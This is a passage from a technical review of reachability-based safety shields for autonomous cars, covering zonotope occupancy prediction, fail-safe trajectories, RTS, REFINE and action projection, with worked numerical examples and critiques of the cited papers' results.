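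SPOT therefore computes a second set from the limits in the table below, which are based on engine power and rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. If SPOT detects a driver breaking a limit, it relaxes that limit for that driver only.

| Assumed limit | Effect on the prediction | After a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The vehicle stops accelerating at a set margin above the speed limit, or earlier if it or its tyres cannot go faster | SPOT raises the margin |
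| Engine power | At higher speeds, the possible acceleration falls in inverse proportion to speed | SPOT removes the limit |
| No reversing | The vehicle does not drive backwards in its lane | SPOT includes reversing |
| Lane choice | The vehicle enters only lanes with the same driving direction | SPOT adds the other lanes |

The predicted occupancy is the overlap of the two sets. This is sound because each set contains everything the driver may do, so their overlap does too. Leaving out a traffic rule makes the prediction larger but never unsafe. SPOT also subtracts the space directly in front of the shielded car, where the law forbids others to merge. It has to underestimate that space, since subtracting too much would remove positions that another driver may legally take.

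Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, added pedestrians, right of way and road users that the sensors cannot see. If a parked van hides part of a side street, the program places a phantom vehicle where the edge of the visible area crosses the street, and treats its speed as anything from zero to the program's maximum. A phantom pedestrian can also walk in any direction. The program then predicts the phantoms' movements in the same way as those of the road users it has detected.

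The 2020 version also corrects the earlier assumption that each vehicle's heading stays constant. A vehicle at 20 m/s that accelerates sideways at 8 m/s² can turn by almost 24 degrees in one second. At that angle, a car 4.5 m long and 1.6 m wide extends 1.6 m to each side of its centre instead of 0.8 m. *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, by Koschi and Althoff, extends the method to include how vehicles influence each other. For example, a car cannot drive through a stationary vehicle in front of it.

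*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) argues that such worst-case predictions, although safe, tend to be too cautious and leave the planner too few options. It is one of several attempts to obtain smaller sets. Koschi and Althoff respond to this kind of criticism that the car did not drive too cautiously in their earlier tests. The size of the predicted sets depends heavily on how far ahead the shield looks, because the radius of the circle grows with the square of time. Koschi and Althoff recommend their tool only for the first part of a plan. Krasowski notes that at an urban junction, for example, a loosely drawn safety specification can make standing still the only action that passes.

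### Who would be at fault

The usual goal is legal safety, which means the autonomous car must not cause a collision. If everyone on the road met this standard, there would be no collisions. Passive safety requires only that the car be at rest when a collision happens. A car that stops in the middle of a junction without right of way may be passively safe and still be at fault.

Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that some people will object to any limit on what other drivers might do. They answer that the limits come from the law, and that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. But drivers break the law, and it may be too late to relax a rule after a violation. SPOT detects an illegal lane change by comparing the vehicle's current lane with its previous one, so it assumes that an oncoming driver who is drifting towards the centre line will stay on the correct side until a measurement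 places the vehicle in the wrong lane. The 2020 version lets engineers widen each lane by a margin, but this covers only small drifts.

### Testing two zonotopes for contact

The shield now has one set for its own car and one for each obstacle, and it must check whether the car's set intersects any of the others. Two zonotopes (c₁, G₁) and (c₂, G₂) intersect if and only if c₁ lies in the zonotope (c₂, [G₁ G₂]). The shield therefore adds the generators of the first set to the second and checks whether the enlarged set contains the first set's center.

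To see why, suppose the two sets share a point. Then c₁ + G₁β = c₂ + G₂γ for some factors β and γ between −1 and 1, so c₁ = c₂ + G₂γ − G₁β. Since −β has the same limits as β, the right-hand side is a point of the enlarged zonotope. The same steps in reverse prove the other direction.

In the plane, arithmetic is enough to check whether two zonotopes with centers c₁ and c₂ intersect. For each generator of either set, let n be a unit vector perpendicular to it. If |n·(c₁ − c₂)| is larger than the sum of |n·g| over all generators g of both sets for at least one n, the sets are apart. Otherwise, they touch or overlap.

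Suppose two cars are both 4.5 m long and 1.6 m wide. One points straight ahead and the other diagonally to the left, with its centre 4 m ahead of the first car's centre and 1 m to the right. Boxes aligned with the first car and drawn around each car overlap, because the centres would need to be 4.4 m apart lengthwise or 3.0 m apart sideways for the boxes to be separate. But the centres are 3.54 m apart when measured at right angles to the second car's long side, and the cars' half-widths in that direction add up to 2.96 m. The cars are therefore at least 0.58 m apart, and a shield that used boxes would have rejected a safe action.

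### Covering the time between samples

Many programs that predict traffic give positions only at separate moments. *ZAPP!* (Paparusso, Kousik and colleagues, 2024) fills the gaps between these moments with zonotopes. A neural network first predicts a probability distribution for each agent's position every 0.1 s. ZAPP then draws a zonotope around the likely part of each distribution and stretches it in a straight line halfway towards the predicted positions before and after.

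If a car's predicted centre is at 10 m and then at 20 m, the first stretched set covers the centre's path from 10 to 15 m and the second from 15 to 20 m.

The stretched sets are approximate and can leave out positions the car may occupy. A turning car does not follow the straight line, and the uncertainty may grow along the way. For example, if the position is uncertain by 0.5 m at the first moment and by 1.5 m at the second, it may be uncertain by about 1 m just before the halfway point, where the first set still allows only 0.5 m. Other agents may also move outside the likely part of the predicted distribution. CORA's enclosures for whole time intervals do not have these gaps, but ZAPP's sets let a planner calculate how a small change in the plan would affect the distance to a collision, and improve the plan accordingly.

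Paparusso and colleagues tested ZAPP in a simulated hallway with ten other moving agents. It crashed in 3.3 per cent of the runs, compared with 30 per cent for MATS, an earlier method that checked only the sampled moments. All the reported percentages would fit a total of 30 runs, so 3.3 per cent would be a single crash. The two methods also differ in more than the stretching. When ZAPP did not update its predictions to match changes in its own plan, it crashed in 53.3 per cent of the runs, even with the stretched sets. Finding a plan took 4.3 s on average, but the planner was supposed to produce a new one every 0.5 s.

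### Why every plan must end safely

A check that covers only a short time can approve a plan that makes a later crash unavoidable. The shield that Kochdumper and colleagues tested in simulated traffic checks only the next 0.8 s, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 16 m. If a lorry is standing 20 m ahead, continuing at that speed passes the check, although the car can no longer stop in time. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that their basic shield's guarantee covers only the period it checks, and they suggest extending it by adding a fail-safe planner or making every plan end in a safe stop.

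How early the car has to start braking follows from the stopping distance. At speed v, with a delay T before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the car needs

d = vT + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 m. If the measured speed may be 0.5 m/s too low, the shield has to use 20.5 m/s, and the distance rises to about 36.5 m. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s with the same delay needs 60 m to stop.

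A moving vehicle ahead also needs distance to stop, so the car can follow more closely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff subtract that vehicle's braking distance from the car's stopping distance. Behind a lorry driving at 15 m/s, the car in the example then needs 20.9 m. This assumes that both can brake equally hard. If the lorry could brake at 10 m/s², the car would need almost 3 m more. Krasowski and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.32 s and a deceleration of 11.5 m/s², so a car at 20 m/s stops in less than 24 m instead of 35 m. Such hard braking requires very good tyres on a dry road.

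The shield can guarantee safety indefinitely if every plan ends with a braking manoeuvre. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff join a short stretch of the intended drive to a fail-safe manoeuvre and verify the two as one plan. While the car drives this stretch, the shield tries to verify a new plan that begins where the stretch ends. If verification fails, the car carries out the stored fail-safe manoeuvre.

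The induction from one plan to the next works only if the stored manoeuvre is still safe when the next plan is made. It stays safe because the earlier prediction covered everything other road users were allowed to do, so the space they can still reach lies inside the space predicted earlier.

This holds only while the assumptions about the other drivers stay the same. If a driver breaks a rule and SPOT relaxes that rule, the new prediction may cover space that the old one did not, and the stored manoeuvre may no longer be safe. The car must also stop somewhere it can remain, which rules out a level crossing, for example.

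Because the car keeps moving while the shield computes, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed time for the computation. The shield first predicts the set of positions the car could be in when that time is up, then starts the verification from the whole set.

### Checking plans during the drive

Pek, Koschi and Althoff place their safety layer between the program that plans the drive and the controller that steers the car. They estimate that there are about 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, even with only 20 possible values for each quantity, so testing them all in advance is impossible. Their program searches for the latest point on the intended path at which a fail-safe manoeuvre can still branch off. It then finds a smooth manoeuvre from that point and stores the verified plan in a separate memory, so that the controller can still carry it out if the computer fails. In their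 motorway example, the fail-safe manoeuvre takes the car onto the hard shoulder.

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already verified manoeuvres during test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, later applied the approach to legal safety in arbitrary urban traffic. They tested it in critical situations recorded in real city traffic, and the car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored other road users. Such a planner will regularly propose dangerous plans, so this is a demanding test of the safety layer.

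In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a statement from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff, one of the developers, also says that the safety layer did not make the car drive any worse in the simulations. When recorded traffic is replayed, however, the recorded drivers cannot react to what the tested car does. The results support the claim that the layer filters out unsafe plans, but they cannot show how often real drivers would break its assumptions.

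Pek and Althoff (2021) developed the search for fail-safe manoeuvres further in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. They explain that existing methods were not ready for use in vehicles because they were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more, could not guarantee safety for an unlimited time in every situation, and often offered no alternative to an unsafe plan. Koschi and Althoff had reported in 2020 that their prediction could keep up with 50 updates a second, but prediction is only part of the work.

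Because the safety layer checks each plan regardless of how the planner produced it, the planner can also be a learning agent. Krasowski and colleagues used SPOT with an agent that learns to change lanes on a motorway. They add a full-braking manoeuvre to the end of each planned trajectory and check whether the car could still stop safely. The car never carries out this manoeuvre. If no plan passes, a verified cruise control takes over and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

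## Checking a proposed trajectory and replacing it

If the agent chooses a whole trajectory that already ends at a standstill, the shield does not have to add a braking manoeuvre. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield that works this way. The shield computes the reachable sets of all available trajectories before the drive. On the road, it checks the trajectory the agent has chosen and, if that trajectory could lead to a collision, replaces it with a similar one that is safe.

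### Plans that end at a standstill

In the car version of RTS, the agent picks two plan parameters, a target speed and a target lateral position. The plan starts from the car's current speed and heading, and these four values determine one smooth trajectory. The car reaches the target speed after 2 s and the target position after 4 s, and stops after 6 s. The agent proposes a new plan every 2 s, and the previous plan is the stored fail-safe manoeuvre.

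For the first 2 s, the planned speed is

v(t) = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀)(3s² − 2s³), with s = t/2,

where v₀ is the current speed and v₁ the target speed. The speed then falls to zero along a curve of the same shape over the remaining 4 s. Because the curve is symmetric, the average speed in each part lies halfway between the speeds at its two ends. With speeds in m/s, the car covers v₀ + v₁ metres before it starts to brake and another 2v₁ metres while braking.

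A feedback controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan. The agent therefore makes only the driving decision, outputting two numbers every 2 s instead of a stream of steering commands.

### One set for the plans and one for the error

Before the drive, Shao and colleagues divide the 6 s into 120 intervals. For each interval, they use CORA to compute a zonotope that contains the planned positions for every choice of parameters. The parameters are constant entries of the state, like the action in the later shield of Kochdumper and colleagues, so the shield can slice each zonotope at particular parameter values.

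Tracking error is the difference between a car's planned and actual motion. To bound it, Shao and colleagues simulate a more detailed model of the car following a range of plans. At each moment, they take the area the car's body covers, subtract the planned position of its centre, and draw the smallest box around the results. These boxes form the error set. They can be rotated to fit a turned car, so they are tighter than the zonotopes in earlier work, where a single shape had to cover every rotation of the body.

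While the car is driving, the shield takes the Minkowski sum of the planning set and the error set, then slices the result for the car's current state and the plan the agent chose. If the error set is large enough, the slice contains all the road space the car's body could cover while following that plan.

Suppose a car is driving at 3 m/s, an obstacle begins 10 m ahead of its centre, and the error set reaches 2.6 m ahead of the planned centre. The agent proposes a target speed v₁ of 4 m/s, straight ahead. After 2 s, the planned centre is at 7 m and the front of the slice is at 9.6 m, so the car is clear. But the plan ends with the centre at 15 m, past the start of the obstacle. For the whole plan to stay clear, 3 + 3v₁ + 2.6 must be less than 10, so the target speed must be below 1.47 m/s.

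### Finding a replacement

When the agent's plan fails the check, RTS generates sample plans that start from the car's current speed and heading. It sorts them by how far their parameters are from the agent's choice and takes the first one that clears every obstacle in every time interval. As printed, the pseudocode would accept a sample after testing it against one obstacle in one interval, but the safety proof requires checking all obstacles and intervals. If no sample passes, the car continues with its stored plan.

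The shield can test many samples with little computation because most of the work is the same for all of them. It enlarges each obstacle by the generators that do not depend on the agent's choice and describes the edges of the enlarged shape with inequalities. Each sample then reduces to one point per time interval, and the plan is clear of the obstacle if every point violates at least one of the inequalities.

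When the shield measures the distance between two plans, it counts a change of 1 m/s in speed the same as a shift of 1 m to the side. In the example, slowing from 4 to 1.4 m/s is a distance of 2.6, and moving 1 m to the side at the original speed is a distance of 1. If both plans clear the obstacle, RTS swerves because that plan is closer to the original. A designer who wants the car to slow down instead would need to weight the two parameters differently.

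The replacement is the sampled safe plan nearest to the proposed one, but there may be a nearer safe plan between the samples. If the only safe plans lie in a narrow range, the samples can miss it, and the car stops even though it could have kept driving.

### The car experiment

Shao and colleagues trained their agents with Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), a standard algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. It trains one neural network to choose actions and two to estimate the total future reward, and uses the lower of the two estimates. The simulated car had to cover 500 m of a three-lane road with obstacles as quickly as possible. Each agent trained for 20,000 episodes and then drove 500 more for evaluation.

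The experiments compared RTS with an unshielded agent, a version of RTS limited to a fixed list of plans, and Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD), an earlier planner that also uses reachable sets. RTD has no learning agent and picks each plan by optimising over a short stretch of road, either for the same reward that the agents use or for progress towards a waypoint from a hand-tuned route planner.

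| Method | Goal reached | Safe stop | Collision | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS | 100% | 0% | 0% | 121 |
| RTS with a fixed list of plans | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% | 87 |
| Unshielded agent | 82.4% | 0% | 17.6% | 78 |
| RTD with waypoints | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 53 |
| RTD with the agents' reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | −168 |

During training, the unshielded agent crashed in 40.2 per cent of its episodes and the agent with RTS in none. The shielded agent learned to drive slowly near obstacles and fast elsewhere, and its reported rate of safety interventions in the evaluation was only 3.3 per cent. With the fixed list, the agent could not set its speed finely enough to make some of the turns and got stuck. RTD with the agents' reward got stuck far more often because it plans only over a short horizon. Hand-tuned waypoints make up for much of this limitation, and training does the same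 for the agent without hand-tuning.

RTS took an average of 0.058 s of the available 2 s to check and replace a plan. Shao and colleagues chose the long 2 s interval because agents that could change plans more often kept switching lanes.

The obstacles in this experiment stand still, and the car's top speed is 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. Shao and colleagues left out moving traffic because they cannot guarantee safety against other road users who may act maliciously, though they note that predictions of traffic could be added.

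The zero collisions are also not evidence that the model of the car is right. The simulated car follows the same equations that produced the error set, so a mistake in those equations would affect both and cause no crash. For example, the paper gives the car's forward velocity along the road as v cos ψ − v_lat cos ψ, where v_lat is its sideways speed. The second cosine should be a sine. This is probably a misprint, but the experiment could not have revealed the same mistake in the code.

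### When the corners are enough

The safety theorem for RTS assumes that, for every allowed start and every plan, the error set contains the area covered by the car's body relative to the plan. The rest of the proof follows from properties of zonotopes. Whether the assumption holds depends on how Shao and colleagues choose the drives they simulate.

The tracking error depends on the two plan parameters and on the car's starting speed, heading and steering angle. Shao and colleagues divide the starting values into 130 boxes, with 13 intervals for the heading, 2 for the speed and 5 for the steering angle. For each box, they simulate only the corners, where each of the five quantities is at one end of its interval. This gives 2⁵ = 32 simulated drives per box, or 4,160 in total.

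They justify this with a proof for a single actuator that moves along a line. The plan has a constant acceleration k, and the controller sets the actuator's acceleration from its errors in position and speed. The position error e then satisfies

ë = γ₁e + γ₂ė − k,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the controller's settings. Both e and ė are zero at the start. The equation is linear, so its solution is e(t) = k·h(t), with the same function h for every k. Doubling k doubles the error at every moment, which means that the largest error always occurs at one end of the range of k. According to Shao and colleagues, a similar result holds for the smoother plans used in the experiments, and an actuator that reaches its limit does not change the conclusion.

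To apply this to a car, they assume that its actuators behave like the one in the proof and that the largest actuator errors produce the largest error in the car's position. The second assumption can fail when the car turns. Suppose a car drives 5 m at a constant heading. It travels 4.78 m along the road if the heading is 0.3 radians to either side, and the full 5 m if the heading is zero. A box drawn around the results for the two extreme headings would miss the result for zero heading by 22 cm.

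Splitting the range into small intervals makes this gap much smaller. The middle interval of the 13 heading intervals extends only 0.023 radians to each side, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 1 mm there. A designer could cover such gaps with a small margin, but the proof for one actuator does not establish how large it has to be. The simulations also sample each time interval only at separate moments, so the error between those moments needs a margin too.

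The number of drives grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which Shao and colleagues name as a limitation. A model with tyre slip has two extra variables, so each box has four times as many corners. If the designer also splits each new variable into five intervals, there are 25 times as many boxes, and the number of drives rises from 4,160 to 416,000.

### Bounding the car and its controller together

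The alternative to sampling is to compute the reachable set of the detailed car model while its controller follows a plan. Shao and colleagues had decided against this because the tracking error is nonlinear and high-dimensional, so the available tools gave sets too large to be useful. *REFINE* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) solved much of this problem by changing the controller.

Their model of the car has six state variables and includes tyre slip. It also adds an unknown error to each of the equations for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The controller calculates which force the front tyres must produce to cancel the known nonlinear terms. For a speed error e, what remains is

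ė = −(K + κM + φ)e + Δ.

Here Δ is the unknown model error, M is the limit on its size, and K, κ and φ are positive controller settings. If e reaches M/(K + κM + φ), the correction is as strong as the worst possible Δ, so an error that starts at zero cannot grow past this value. For example, with M = 0.5 m/s², K = 2, κ = 4 and φ = 1, the speed stays within 0.1 m/s of the plan. The controller raises κ and φ while an error persists, which tightens the bound.

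A car has too few controls to cancel all the nonlinear terms, so some remain in the equation for the sideways speed. But the controlled car is close enough to linear for CORA to compute reasonably tight zonotopes. The plan parameters and starting velocities are again constant entries of the state, so the program can slice the zonotopes for both. It doesn't have to simulate any corners, and the sets cover every start and plan in the chosen ranges.

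REFINE's guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Engineers must estimate M from recorded drives, and that estimate must also hold on the road. The tyres must stay in the range where force is proportional to slip, which Liu and colleagues check on the computed sets before the drive. Below 0.15 m/s, they assume that the car stops within a fixed time, because it did so in their experiments. They also assume that the program has an exact prediction of the car's state at the start of the next plan, and a conservative prediction of the traffic from an outside source.

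The sensors have to detect any obstacle that could reach the car before the plan ends. REFINE requires a sensor range larger than the total time for planning and driving multiplied by the sum of the top speeds of the car and the traffic, plus half the car's diagonal. If that time is 6 s and both top speeds are 25 m/s, the range has to exceed 302 m.

Under these conditions, the car is never at fault, by which Liu and colleagues mean that it is passively safe. REFINE finds its plan by numerical optimisation, without a learning agent, but its sets could check an agent's plans as those of RTS do. Liu and colleagues tested REFINE in simulation with a full-size vehicle model and on a one-tenth-scale race car.

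### From an obstacle course to a motorway

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding based Reachable Zonotopes for Autonomous Vehicles* (Raeesi, Khosravi and Sarhadi, 2025) applies the scheme behind RTS to a motorway with moving traffic. Its plans have the same two parameters and end in a stop, and its reachable set is again the sum of a planning set and an error set. The car steers towards a point on the plan a short distance ahead.

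This shield picks the safe action with the highest estimated reward as the replacement, whereas RTS would choose the safe plan most similar to the agent's proposal. The agent sends the shield a list of actions sorted by estimated reward. For each action in turn, one model predicts the resulting state and a second model checks whether a safe trajectory exists from there. The shield forwards the first action that passes this check. The reward estimates are poor early in training, which makes the car drive badly but does not affect the safety check.

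This two-part check matches the Safety Checking Shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Zoon, 2021). The two models have the same names and requirements in both works. The first model may never predict a state that is safer than the real one, and the second must use the worst case for anything uncertain. If both requirements hold, every action the shield allows leads to a state from which the vehicle can stay safe.

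Zoon's version uses braking distances instead of zonotopes. When the agent follows another vehicle, the first model treats that vehicle as stationary. The second accepts the predicted state if the car could then brake to a stop and still be 10 m away. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s with a gap of 25 m, each action lasts 1 s, and full braking decelerates the car at 8 m/s². If the agent ranks accelerating first and braking last, the shield works through the ranking as follows.

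| Action | Speed after 1 s | Gap after 1 s | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 12 m/s | 14 m | 19 m | Rejected |
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 15 m | 16.25 m | Rejected |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 8 m/s | 16 m | 14 m | Passed on |

In the CARLA simulator, Zoon's shielded agents had no collisions during or after training, and drove about as efficiently as an unshielded agent or better. The tests covered an empty straight road and a single lane with traffic. Zoon assumed that nothing irregular happens, such as a child running into the road, and that the shield knows exactly how much each action accelerates the car.

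Zoon points out that a sorted list requires a finite number of actions. The thesis uses an algorithm that estimates a value for each of 11 throttle and brake settings, so the list is easy to produce. Raeesi and colleagues use TD3, which outputs a single action from a continuous range, not a list. They describe their action space as continuous but also define it as five manoeuvres: change to the fast lane, change to the slow lane, drive faster, drive slower, or maintain speed and lane. One of TD3's value networks could rank a finite set of candidate plans, which would reconcile the two descriptions. The paper does not mention such a step, so anyone rebuilding the shield would have to decide how to produce the list.

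### The results on the motorway

Raeesi and colleagues used MOBATSim, a MATLAB simulator for training and validating autonomous vehicles. As in the RTS experiment, the car had to cover 500 m, and the agents trained for 20,000 episodes and drove 500 evaluation episodes. The comparison included an unshielded TD3 agent, RTS, and a method called SAILR.

| Result | Raeesi and colleagues | Unshielded TD3 | RTS | SAILR |
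|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 100% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Safe stop | 0% | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| Collision | 0% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| Sum of these outcomes | 100% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Mean speed | 19.1 m/s | 19.2 m/s | 18.7 m/s | 19.2 m/s |
| Reward | 86 | 63 | 78 | 68 |
| Average planning time | 0.056 s | 0.000014 s | 0.065 s | 0.030 s |

The three outcomes add up to all 500 episodes only in the first column. For the other methods, 30 episodes are missing for the unshielded agent, 30 for RTS and 20 for SAILR. According to the paper, an episode can also end when the car leaves the road or runs out of time. These cases could explain the missing episodes, but leaving the road is a safety failure, while running out of time means the car drove too cautiously. If all 30 missing episodes of the unshielded agent ended off the road, its rate of dangerous outcomes would be 18 per cent instead of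 12.

SAILR's collisions are easier to interpret, because its theory allows for some. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed it for cases where no model of the surroundings is available. It needs a backup policy, such as braking, and an estimate Q(s, a) of the probability of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy takes over from there. The backup policy intervenes whenever the estimated risk of a exceeds that of the backup's own action by more than a threshold η. To the agent, an intervention looks like the end of the episode with a reward of −1, so it learns to avoid such actions.

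With suitable estimates, the probability of entering an unsafe state, weighted less at later times by the discount factor γ, is at most q + η/(1 − γ), where q is the estimated risk of the backup policy at the start and η is the intervention threshold. For q = 0.01, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.11, so even a tiny threshold can permit a noticeable risk. A collision rate of 2 per cent is compatible with this kind of guarantee. Wagener and colleagues also intend the trained policy to drive without the intervention, which adds a term to the bound for imperfect training. Raeesi and colleagues do not say whether the intervention was switched on during their evaluation.

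The gap of 12 percentage points between RTS and the new shield is harder to explain. Both use the same kind of plans and reachable sets, and RTS reached the goal every time in its own car experiment, though with stationary obstacles and at much lower speeds. Raeesi and colleagues attribute their success to the agent's automating the high-level driving decisions, which RTS also automates. The ranked list may explain the gap, since it lets the agent's own values guide the replacement. Testing this would require running both replacement rules with the same reachable sets and controller.

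The paper states that the reward did not need a collision penalty, but the reward it defines includes a penalty of 200 for a collision and a smaller one for getting close to other vehicles. So it is unclear how much of the good driving comes from the shield and how much from the reward.

### What the traffic did

The shielded car averaged 19.1 m/s and reached at most 24.9 m/s in a test where the other vehicles drove at a constant 20 m/s and did not change direction. Such vehicles are easy to predict, so the experiment gives no evidence about traffic that brakes or changes lane. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 50 m in 2.5 s. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, and a prediction that assumes constant speed is wrong by 25 m. Raeesi and colleagues require the predicted state to be at least as dangerous as the real one, but they do not set limits on how other drivers brake or steer, as SPOT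 does.

The car's own motion is also harder to bound at these speeds. Raeesi and colleagues find the tracking error by random sampling. They expect the error to be largest when the car's initial speed is as far as possible from the planned speed, and choose their samples accordingly. This is a weaker basis than the corners in RTS, which are supported by a proof for a simplified actuator. Their detailed model also assumes that the turning rate follows the steering immediately, but a real car's turning rate takes a moment to build up. Sampling from the model cannot reveal the error this causes.

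The stop at the end of each plan also needs adjusting for motorway speeds. With the speed curve from RTS, peak braking is 1.5 times the average. Stopping from 5 m/s in 4 s requires at most 1.9 m/s², but stopping from 25 m/s in the same time requires up to 9.4 m/s², which is more than most roads allow. To stay below 8 m/s² when stopping from 25 m/s, the car needs 4.7 s and 59 m. Raeesi and colleagues do not give the times in their plans, so how hard the fail-safe manoeuvre brakes cannot be worked out from the paper. The manoeuvre would also stop the car in a motorway lane.

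Planning takes 0.056 s on average over all the planning steps, measured on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. That is short enough for ten new plans a second, and at 25 m/s the car covers 1.4 m while the shield computes. The slowest steps matter more for safety than the average, because those are the ones in which the car has to fall back on its stored plan.

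## Moving an unsafe action to a safe one

RTS picks its replacement from a limited number of samples, so it can miss a safe plan closer to the agent's proposal. Action projection instead solves an optimisation problem to find the action nearest to the proposal among all those that pass the safety check. The shield by Kochdumper and colleagues does this with polynomial zonotopes. It works with the car's inputs, such as acceleration and steering, and with the full equations of motion, so it needs neither a prepared family of plans nor a separate set for the tracking error.

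### From an overlap to limits on the action

The shield first computes one reachable set for all the actions the agent could take. It adds the action to the state so that the action's factors remain in the formula for the set.

An obstacle is an area with straight sides, and a point is outside the obstacle if it lies beyond at least one side. The shield inserts the formula for the reachable set into the equation of each side, which gives a polynomial in the factors. It then sets the factors for the disturbance, the measurement error and the approximation error to their worst values, which moves each side of the obstacle outwards, as in RTS. This leaves one condition on the action for each side, and the action avoids the obstacle if it meets at least one of them.

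The shield does this for every obstacle and every time interval in which the reachable set overlaps that obstacle. A safe action must meet at least one condition for each overlap.

Projection can also use a control barrier function, which separates safe states from potentially unsafe ones. Kochdumper and colleagues preferred reachable sets partly because a suitable barrier function is hard to find when obstacles move.

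### An example with two inputs

To illustrate the method, Kochdumper and colleagues use a small artificial system. Its state starts at (0, 0) and follows the equations

ẋ₁ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w and ẋ₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂.

The input u₁ ranges from −1 to 0, u₂ from 0 to 2, and the disturbance w from −0.01 to 0.01. In terms of the factors α₁ and α₂, u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂. The unsafe set contains the states where 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8.

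For constant inputs, the computed reachable set after 1 s is

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β,
x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂,

where β stands for everything the agent cannot choose. Suppose the agent proposes α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0. The state after 1 s is then about (3.52, 1.35), give or take 0.1 in x₁. This makes 4x₁ + x₂ about 15.4 and x₁ + 4x₂ about 8.9. Both are above their limits, so the proposal is unsafe.

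A safe action has to bring at least one of the two sums below its limit. For the second sum, the worst case is β = 1, and the condition becomes

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3.

The first sum gives a similar condition with −1.2 on the right-hand side. The nearest action that meets it is about 0.86 from the proposal, so the second condition gives the better solution.

Kochdumper and colleagues give (0.04, 0.2) as the nearest safe action. With these values, the left-hand side is about −0.24, which is larger than −0.3, so the action fails the condition. Solving the problem again with the printed coefficients gives about (0.01, 0.19), at a distance of 0.34 from the proposal. The 2023 journal version contains the same numbers. Rounding may explain the difference, because an uncertainty printed as 0.1 could have been little more than 0.05 before rounding.

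The action (0.04, 0.2) would not have caused a violation. This system is simple enough to solve by hand. After 1 s, x₂ is 1.7 + u₁u₂ and x₁ is 4 + u₁x₂, with an error of at most 0.01, so the second sum is about 7.96, just below the limit of 8. The shield allows for an error ten times as large as the disturbance can cause, and the rest covers the error from approximating the equations. The allowance is this large partly because the shield computes a single error bound for all possible actions, which is larger than the bound for any one action would need to be. This makes little difference here, since the nearest safe action would be 0.32 away with the exact solution instead of 0.34.

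Any projection puts the corrected action exactly on the edge of the region the shield has verified, because a point further inside would be further from the proposed action. A projected action therefore leaves no margin beyond the one already in the reachable sets. If the engineers have underestimated the disturbance or the measurement error, the corrected actions are the first to become dangerous.

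The shield measures distance in factors, which run from −1 to 1 for every input. For a car, changing the acceleration by a tenth of its range therefore counts the same as changing the steering by a tenth of its own. As with RTS, a designer who prefers braking to swerving has to weight the inputs differently.

### Choosing a side to pass

A car can avoid a rectangular obstacle by staying behind it, in front of it, to its left or to its right. For each overlap, the optimisation problem has one extra variable per side, which is either 0 or 1. Exactly one of these variables must be 1, and only the condition for that side applies. This is called a mixed-integer problem because some variables must be whole numbers while others can take any value.

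Ten overlaps with four sides each give 4¹⁰, or more than a million, ways to choose the sides. Solvers can usually rule out most of them without trying each one, but in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of overlaps. If the safe region is convex, the problem needs no whole-number variables. In a test with a small simulated drone, the region was convex and the solver took 0.004 s on average.

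A convex region also has only one point nearest to a given proposal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) assume convexity for this reason, and note that projection sends many different unsafe proposals to the same safe action. Without convexity, two safe actions can be equally near. If an obstacle is straight ahead, for example, swerving left or right may need equally large corrections. A tiny change in the proposal then determines which way the car goes, and the direction could change at the next planning step.

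### Faster versions and what they cost

Kochdumper and colleagues offer three ways to reduce computing time. The first encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope by replacing every power and product of factors with a new, independent factor, which makes all the conditions linear. The solver then minimises the sum of the changes to the factors instead of the straight-line distance, so that the objective is linear too.

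In the example, the nonlinear terms of the second condition can add up to 1.51 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.01. The linear version has to assume that they always do, so the condition becomes

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ ≤ −2.31.

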